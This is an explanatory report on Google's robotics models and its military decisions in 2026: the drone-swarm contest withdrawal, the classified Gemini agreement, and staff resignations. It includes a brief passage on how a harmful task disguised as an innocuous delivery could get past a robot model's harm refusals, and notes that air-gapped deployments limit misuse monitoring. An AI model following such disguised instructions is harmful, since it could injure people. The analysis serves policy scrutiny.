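A robot model also needs a robot to run on, and some manufacturers have made their own promises about weapons. In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics published an open letter, which Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) reproduces in full. They promised not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for them, and not to support others who do so. They also said they would review customers' plans "when possible" and look into technical features that could reduce the risk of weaponization.

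This promise is closer to the 2018 weapons exclusion than anything in Google's current principles is, since it rules out a kind of product regardless of its benefits. It also affects Google indirectly. Boston Dynamics and Agility were among the first companies to test Gemini Robotics, so if someone used Google's model to run an armed Spot, Boston Dynamics would be bound by the promise even though Google would not.

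But Google did not sign the letter, and neither did Apptronik, which makes the Apollo humanoid. The signatories' pledge covered software that "we develop", which does not include Google's. They also wrote that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that states use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. Their immediate concern was individuals who had attached makeshift weapons to robots they had bought. Each company enforces its own promise, and the signatories admitted that their commitment was not enough and asked policymakers to prohibit misuse.

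### Why safe robots can still be weapons

Google DeepMind has published more about preventing accidents with its robots than about who may use them. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, because each has holes but a hazard has to get through all of them to cause an accident. The reasoning model checks whether an action is sensible in the circumstances, low-level controllers handle collisions, balance and force, and the robot's hardware has its own safety mechanisms.

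The company tests part of this with a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV. An earlier version used generated images and videos of scenes that turn from safe to unsafe, and measured whether a model could identify the danger and when to step in. The July 2026 version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests the reasoning model as a supervisor, including whether it refuses unsafe actions, identifies impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

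Google DeepMind reports progress on these problems. Hansen and Xu write that in the company's tests, the new reasoning model stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. The model card reports "significant gains" in following safety instructions. But Google DeepMind has cautioned that its human-detection feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It also evaluated On-Device 2 mainly on standing two-armed robots, leaving the risks of mobile robots outside the model's scope.

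Better safety engineering can prevent accidents, but it may also make a weapon, whose operator intends harm, work better. An army would also want a robot that follows restrictions, keeps clear of the army's own soldiers and asks for guidance when it is unsure of a target. A robot that stops whenever anyone comes near would make a poor weapon, but developers can supply some of the safety rules themselves, so a military developer could supply different ones.

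The reasoning model has roughly the same protections against harmful content as the ordinary Gemini model it builds on, so it might still refuse a plain instruction to hurt someone. It is less likely to refuse an instruction to carry a package to a doorway, because nothing in the wording indicates that the package is a bomb. To prevent that kind of misuse, Google would have to know who the customer was and what the robot was for, and be willing to turn the customer down.

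## What has Google done about military robotics since the change?

Two decisions in early 2026 show how Google applies its new principles to military work. In February it pulled out of a Pentagon contest to build control software for swarms of drones. In April it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. News organisations revealed both decisions, relying largely on unnamed sources and unpublished documents.

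### The drone-swarm contest

The Pentagon launched the contest on 13 January 2026 and offered up to $100 million in prizes. It wanted an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch-based instructions into commands for a fleet of unmanned vehicles, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). The unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, ran the contest with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that oversees drone development.

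Each drone needs at least one trained operator for anything beyond basic tasks. The Pentagon wanted an ordinary service member to direct a mixed group of air, ground and sea vehicles in plain English, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026). One sample order in the guidance for companies was for the vehicles to hold their position and save battery unless a threat crossed a certain line. The software also had to work with patchy communications and might eventually have to run without a cloud connection.

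With an order like that, the software may have to decide what counts as a threat when it cannot reach a person to ask. The Pentagon was aware of this problem and asked in its guidance for displays that would prevent "false assumptions of control". Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the drone group, said in the launch notice that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why.

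The contest had five phases over six months, and companies had to pass each one to continue. Later phases called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination", according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, a copy of a Bloomberg report. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes these phases more bluntly as target acquisition and, ultimately, engagement.

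Google might have argued under its 2018 principles that translating a voice command is harmless in itself. It would have struggled to make that argument about the later stages, because the weapons exclusion covered technology that would "directly facilitate" injury.

### Why did Google withdraw?

Google entered the Pentagon's drone swarm contest anyway, and the Pentagon accepted its proposal, but on 11 February Google told the government that it would not continue. On 28 April, Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) revealed both the entry and the withdrawal. According to records Bloomberg reviewed, Google withdrew after an internal ethics review but officially cited a lack of "resourcing", and several employees who had worked on the project were disappointed to leave it.

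A spokesperson for Google Public Sector, which sells to governments, gave Bloomberg a third version, saying Google had reviewed the project and "decided not to pursue a bid" so it could focus on work where its models are most effective. That description is odd because Google had already submitted a proposal and won a place in the contest before leaving. The spokesperson did not answer questions about the ethics review.

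The records show that the review came before the withdrawal, but not that it was the cause. Google may have lacked the staff, since companies had to be ready to start testing within ten days of selection. But the Pentagon had set that timetable before Google applied, and no report mentions a change in the following weeks that would have made it harder to meet. An ethical objection seems more likely. Google would also have had a motive not to disclose such an objection, because calling the Pentagon's project unethical could hurt its chances of winning future contracts.

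The old exclusions would have made the withdrawal easier to explain, because Google could have pointed to a published rule against weapons. Under the balancing test, it would have to say that the project's benefits did not substantially outweigh its risks. Turner credits the old exclusions with Google's 2018 decision to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract.

### The contest without Google

UAS Vision names OpenAI, Palantir and Elon Musk's company xAI among those the Pentagon picked. OpenAI had a narrow role as a partner to two defence companies that the Pentagon selected. Its technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). It would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have any authority over targets. SpaceX and xAI, by contrast, were reportedly working together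 on the entire project.

If Google only wanted to stay out of targeting, it gave up more than it needed to, because it could have looked for a role like OpenAI's. But a company that supplies one component has little control over what its partners attach to that component.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also applied, but the Pentagon did not select it. The company submitted its proposal during tense negotiations over its limits on military use, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Anthropic had concluded that the work would not cross its red lines.

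The Pentagon carried on, and asked for nearly $54 billion for the drone group in the 2027 financial year, up from $225.9 million, according to Task & Purpose. A Pentagon official said the request brings together spending on all unmanned systems, so the real growth must be smaller than those figures imply. On 19 November, ten months into a contest meant to last six, the department announced that it had "advanced" the orchestrator programme. It named no winners and said it would publish the results once the contest was complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

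The programme evidently continued after Google withdrew, which fits Hassabis's argument that customers can go elsewhere. It is unknown whether the withdrawal worsened or delayed the software.

### The agreement for classified work

Google amended an existing Pentagon contract on 27 April to make Gemini available on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. These terms come from press reports, chiefly one by the technology news site The Information, not from a published contract. Google confirmed to Bloomberg that it had amended the contract. The Pentagon at first declined to comment, but on 1 May it named Google among eight companies with agreements covering AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

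In one clause, which Turner quotes from The Information, the parties agree that Gemini is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons, including choosing their targets, and "should not be used for" either without "appropriate human oversight and control". Under another clause, Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions. Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

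Turner calls the weapons clause non-binding because it uses "should not". That is probably right based on the reported wording, although other parts of the contract could affect how a court would read it. Even if the clause were binding, it would allow autonomous weapons with "appropriate" oversight, a term the reports don't define. It also covers only domestic surveillance, while the exclusion Google deleted in 2025 applied to any surveillance that broke international norms, wherever it took place.

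If Google thought the Pentagon's oversight was inadequate, it could complain, but the veto clause in the reported terms would not let it stop a lawful operation.

A Google spokesperson defended giving the Pentagon access to the company's general-purpose models, telling Bloomberg that this stops short of building custom ones and is "a responsible approach to supporting national security". The spokesperson added that Google remained committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

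Selling access to Gemini involves Google's engineers less closely in a weapon than designing its guidance software would. But adjusting a model's safety filters at one customer's request is also custom work, though on a modest scale. Few people would object to adjustments that let Gemini answer a bomb-disposal team's questions about explosives. The reported terms, however, do not limit the adjustments to cases like that.

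A model's maker can also usually watch for misuse, but Google may not be able to do so here. Turner guesses that the Pentagon runs Gemini on servers inside its own secure facilities, cut off from Google. Google's own products make this plausible. According to EconoTimes, Google Cloud announced in May 2025 that the Pentagon had authorised two of its systems for Impact Level 6, a category of classified work. One was an "air-gapped" appliance, meaning it is isolated from outside networks. Google's staff could not review suspicious requests on such a system as they do for ordinary developers.

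The "consensus" is more limited than it sounds. Anthropic and the Pentagon may have agreed that human oversight is desirable, but they fought over whether a supplier could insist on it. Anthropic had refused similar terms because it wanted explicit restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by designating it a supply chain risk, a label that a federal judge called "Orwellian" while blocking its enforcement. Google had reason to fear similar treatment if it refused, although Turner argues that a refusal by a company of its size would have encouraged others to resist.

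### Does Google's review still work?

The withdrawal from the contest is the best evidence that Google's internal review can still stop work close to weapons. Google had a place in a well-funded programme, its staff wanted to continue, and no published rule required it to leave. Even Turner, who resigned over the April agreement, accepts that the review seems to have real power "at least sometimes, on some projects".

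But he objects to the agreement because Google can't weigh benefits against risks for uses it can't see, and the government won't tell Google if it uses Gemini to help bomb someone. Similarly, he writes, Anthropic's chief executive still does not know what part, if any, Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

Taken literally, the objection would also apply to the cloud computing and office software that Google sells without knowing what each customer does with them. Google can still judge whether the likely uses of those products are good on the whole. It could do the same for the Pentagon, where many uses of Gemini may be as routine as summarising maintenance reports. But judging the uses as a whole gives Google no opportunity to reject the worst ones. The contest came with a written description of a specific military product, so Google's reviewers could turn it down. Under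 the April agreement, the Pentagon can start a new project without asking them.

The two decisions are therefore compatible, but together they offer less protection than the withdrawal does alone. Military engineers could use Gemini to translate spoken orders for drones, which was much of the contest's purpose, without Google building the system itself. The reported terms would allow this if the use was lawful.

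Anthropic made nearly the opposite choices. It was willing to compete in a specific drone project whose purpose it knew, but would not sell general access without limits on use. That involves Anthropic more closely in a particular weapon, but Google knows less about what its technology does, which is the more serious problem for a company that relies on a case-by-case balancing test.

### Does the agreement break the 2018 pledge?

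Hassabis, Dean, Legg and Google DeepMind all signed the 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner argues that the April agreement puts the signatories who work at Google in breach of the pledge, because they build AI for a military that wants such weapons and their company has signed away its ability to restrict how the AI is used. He sees three honest options for them, which are to explain publicly how staying is consistent with the pledge, to say that they no longer hold to it and why, or to quit.

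One objection is that allowing a use is different from supporting it. A company that sells laptops to an army does not support everything the army does with them. Turner anticipates this and answers that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". His answer is persuasive where the supplier had good reason to expect the use and chose not to prevent it. The parties to this contract had clearly thought about autonomous weapons, since they wrote a clause about them.

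That clause may, however, give the signatories a better defence. The pledge does not cover weapons that wait for a person to approve each attack. If "appropriate human oversight and control" requires that approval, the agreement is consistent with the pledge. If a commander can meet the requirement by giving a swarm a general task and watching the screen, the agreement allows weapons that the pledge forbids.

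Signatories also do not necessarily have to leave. The pledge does not mention resignation, and someone who fights a decision from inside a company is not obviously supporting the result. Dean, for example, publicly backed Anthropic's legal challenge to the Pentagon in March. Hassabis's position was harder to defend, because he ran the organisation that makes Gemini when Google signed. Turner is right that signatories with so much influence owe the public an explanation.

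### Protests and resignations

Employees began to organise two months before Google signed. In late February Turner wrote a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop any deal that crossed red lines on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. About 250 people from Google DeepMind and Google's research division signed it within a day or two. In March, 18 Google DeepMind employees signed the legal brief supporting Anthropic.

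Turner quotes a New York Times report that the brief added to some Pentagon officials' worries about relying on Google, which had already dropped Project Maven after staff protests. Those worries may have delayed an agreement, and they gave Google a commercial reason to prove that it would not back out again.

Turner also proposed a 25-page framework of terms that Google could have offered instead. It would have required appropriate human control over each attack and banned using AI to profile people not already under investigation, while allowing missile defence and logistics. He writes that Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, but that they never did. Turner acknowledges that readers can't verify his account of these private exchanges.

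On 27 April, the day Google amended the contract, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter urging him to refuse all classified work. Turner signed, although he thought a ban on all classified contracts was the wrong limit to set. Roughly 4,000 people signed the Maven petition in 2018, according to Tom's Hardware. The smaller number of signatures may partly explain why the 2026 letter failed, but Google's attitude to military work had also changed, and employees could no longer cite a weapons exclusion.

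Some of them then left. Turner resigned after the agreement and knew of one other person who had, René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android platform security. Collins (2026) reports in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* that Mayrhofer considered the decision "unavoidable". Two more researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left Google DeepMind in October. According to EconoTimes, the BBC reported that other staff had left or were preparing to, but gave no total.

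Liguori joined in 2023 to work on routing power more efficiently through electricity grids. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she stopped working the day after the April agreement became known and used sick leave and holiday until she resigned. She also objected to Project Nimbus, Google's contract to supply cloud and AI services to Israel. In her resignation letter she urged colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer believed the technology would have "a net positive impact on society". Google's principles call for the same kind of judgement about benefits and risks, but she reached the opposite conclusion to the company's.

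Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and AI Principles, and that employees have channels for raising concerns. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was neither meaningful nor sufficient for military and classified settings. Google could settle part of this disagreement by publishing how it reviewed the April agreement, or at least who reviewed it and what conditions they asked for.

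### Where Gemini Robotics comes in

Neither decision is evidence that Google has supplied its robot models to an armed force or a weapons maker. Bloomberg's account of the drone contest does not identify the models Google planned to use, and the reports of the April agreement refer to Gemini or to Google's AI models in general.

The software the Pentagon sought through the contest still closely resembles Google's robotics work. It had to take an order in plain language, turn it into a plan and send commands to vehicles from different makers. The embodied reasoning model in Gemini Robotics does something similar when it breaks an instruction into steps and calls a robot's functions. Google said in March 2025 that it was not building its robot models for the military market. Eleven months later, it turned down a chance to do comparable work for drones, which it had applied for.

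The April agreement could matter more for robots if it covers the reasoning model, because military engineers could then connect that model to a ground vehicle or a drone without Google knowing. Access to Gemini on a classified network would not necessarily include the action models, which Google still restricts to selected partners and testers.
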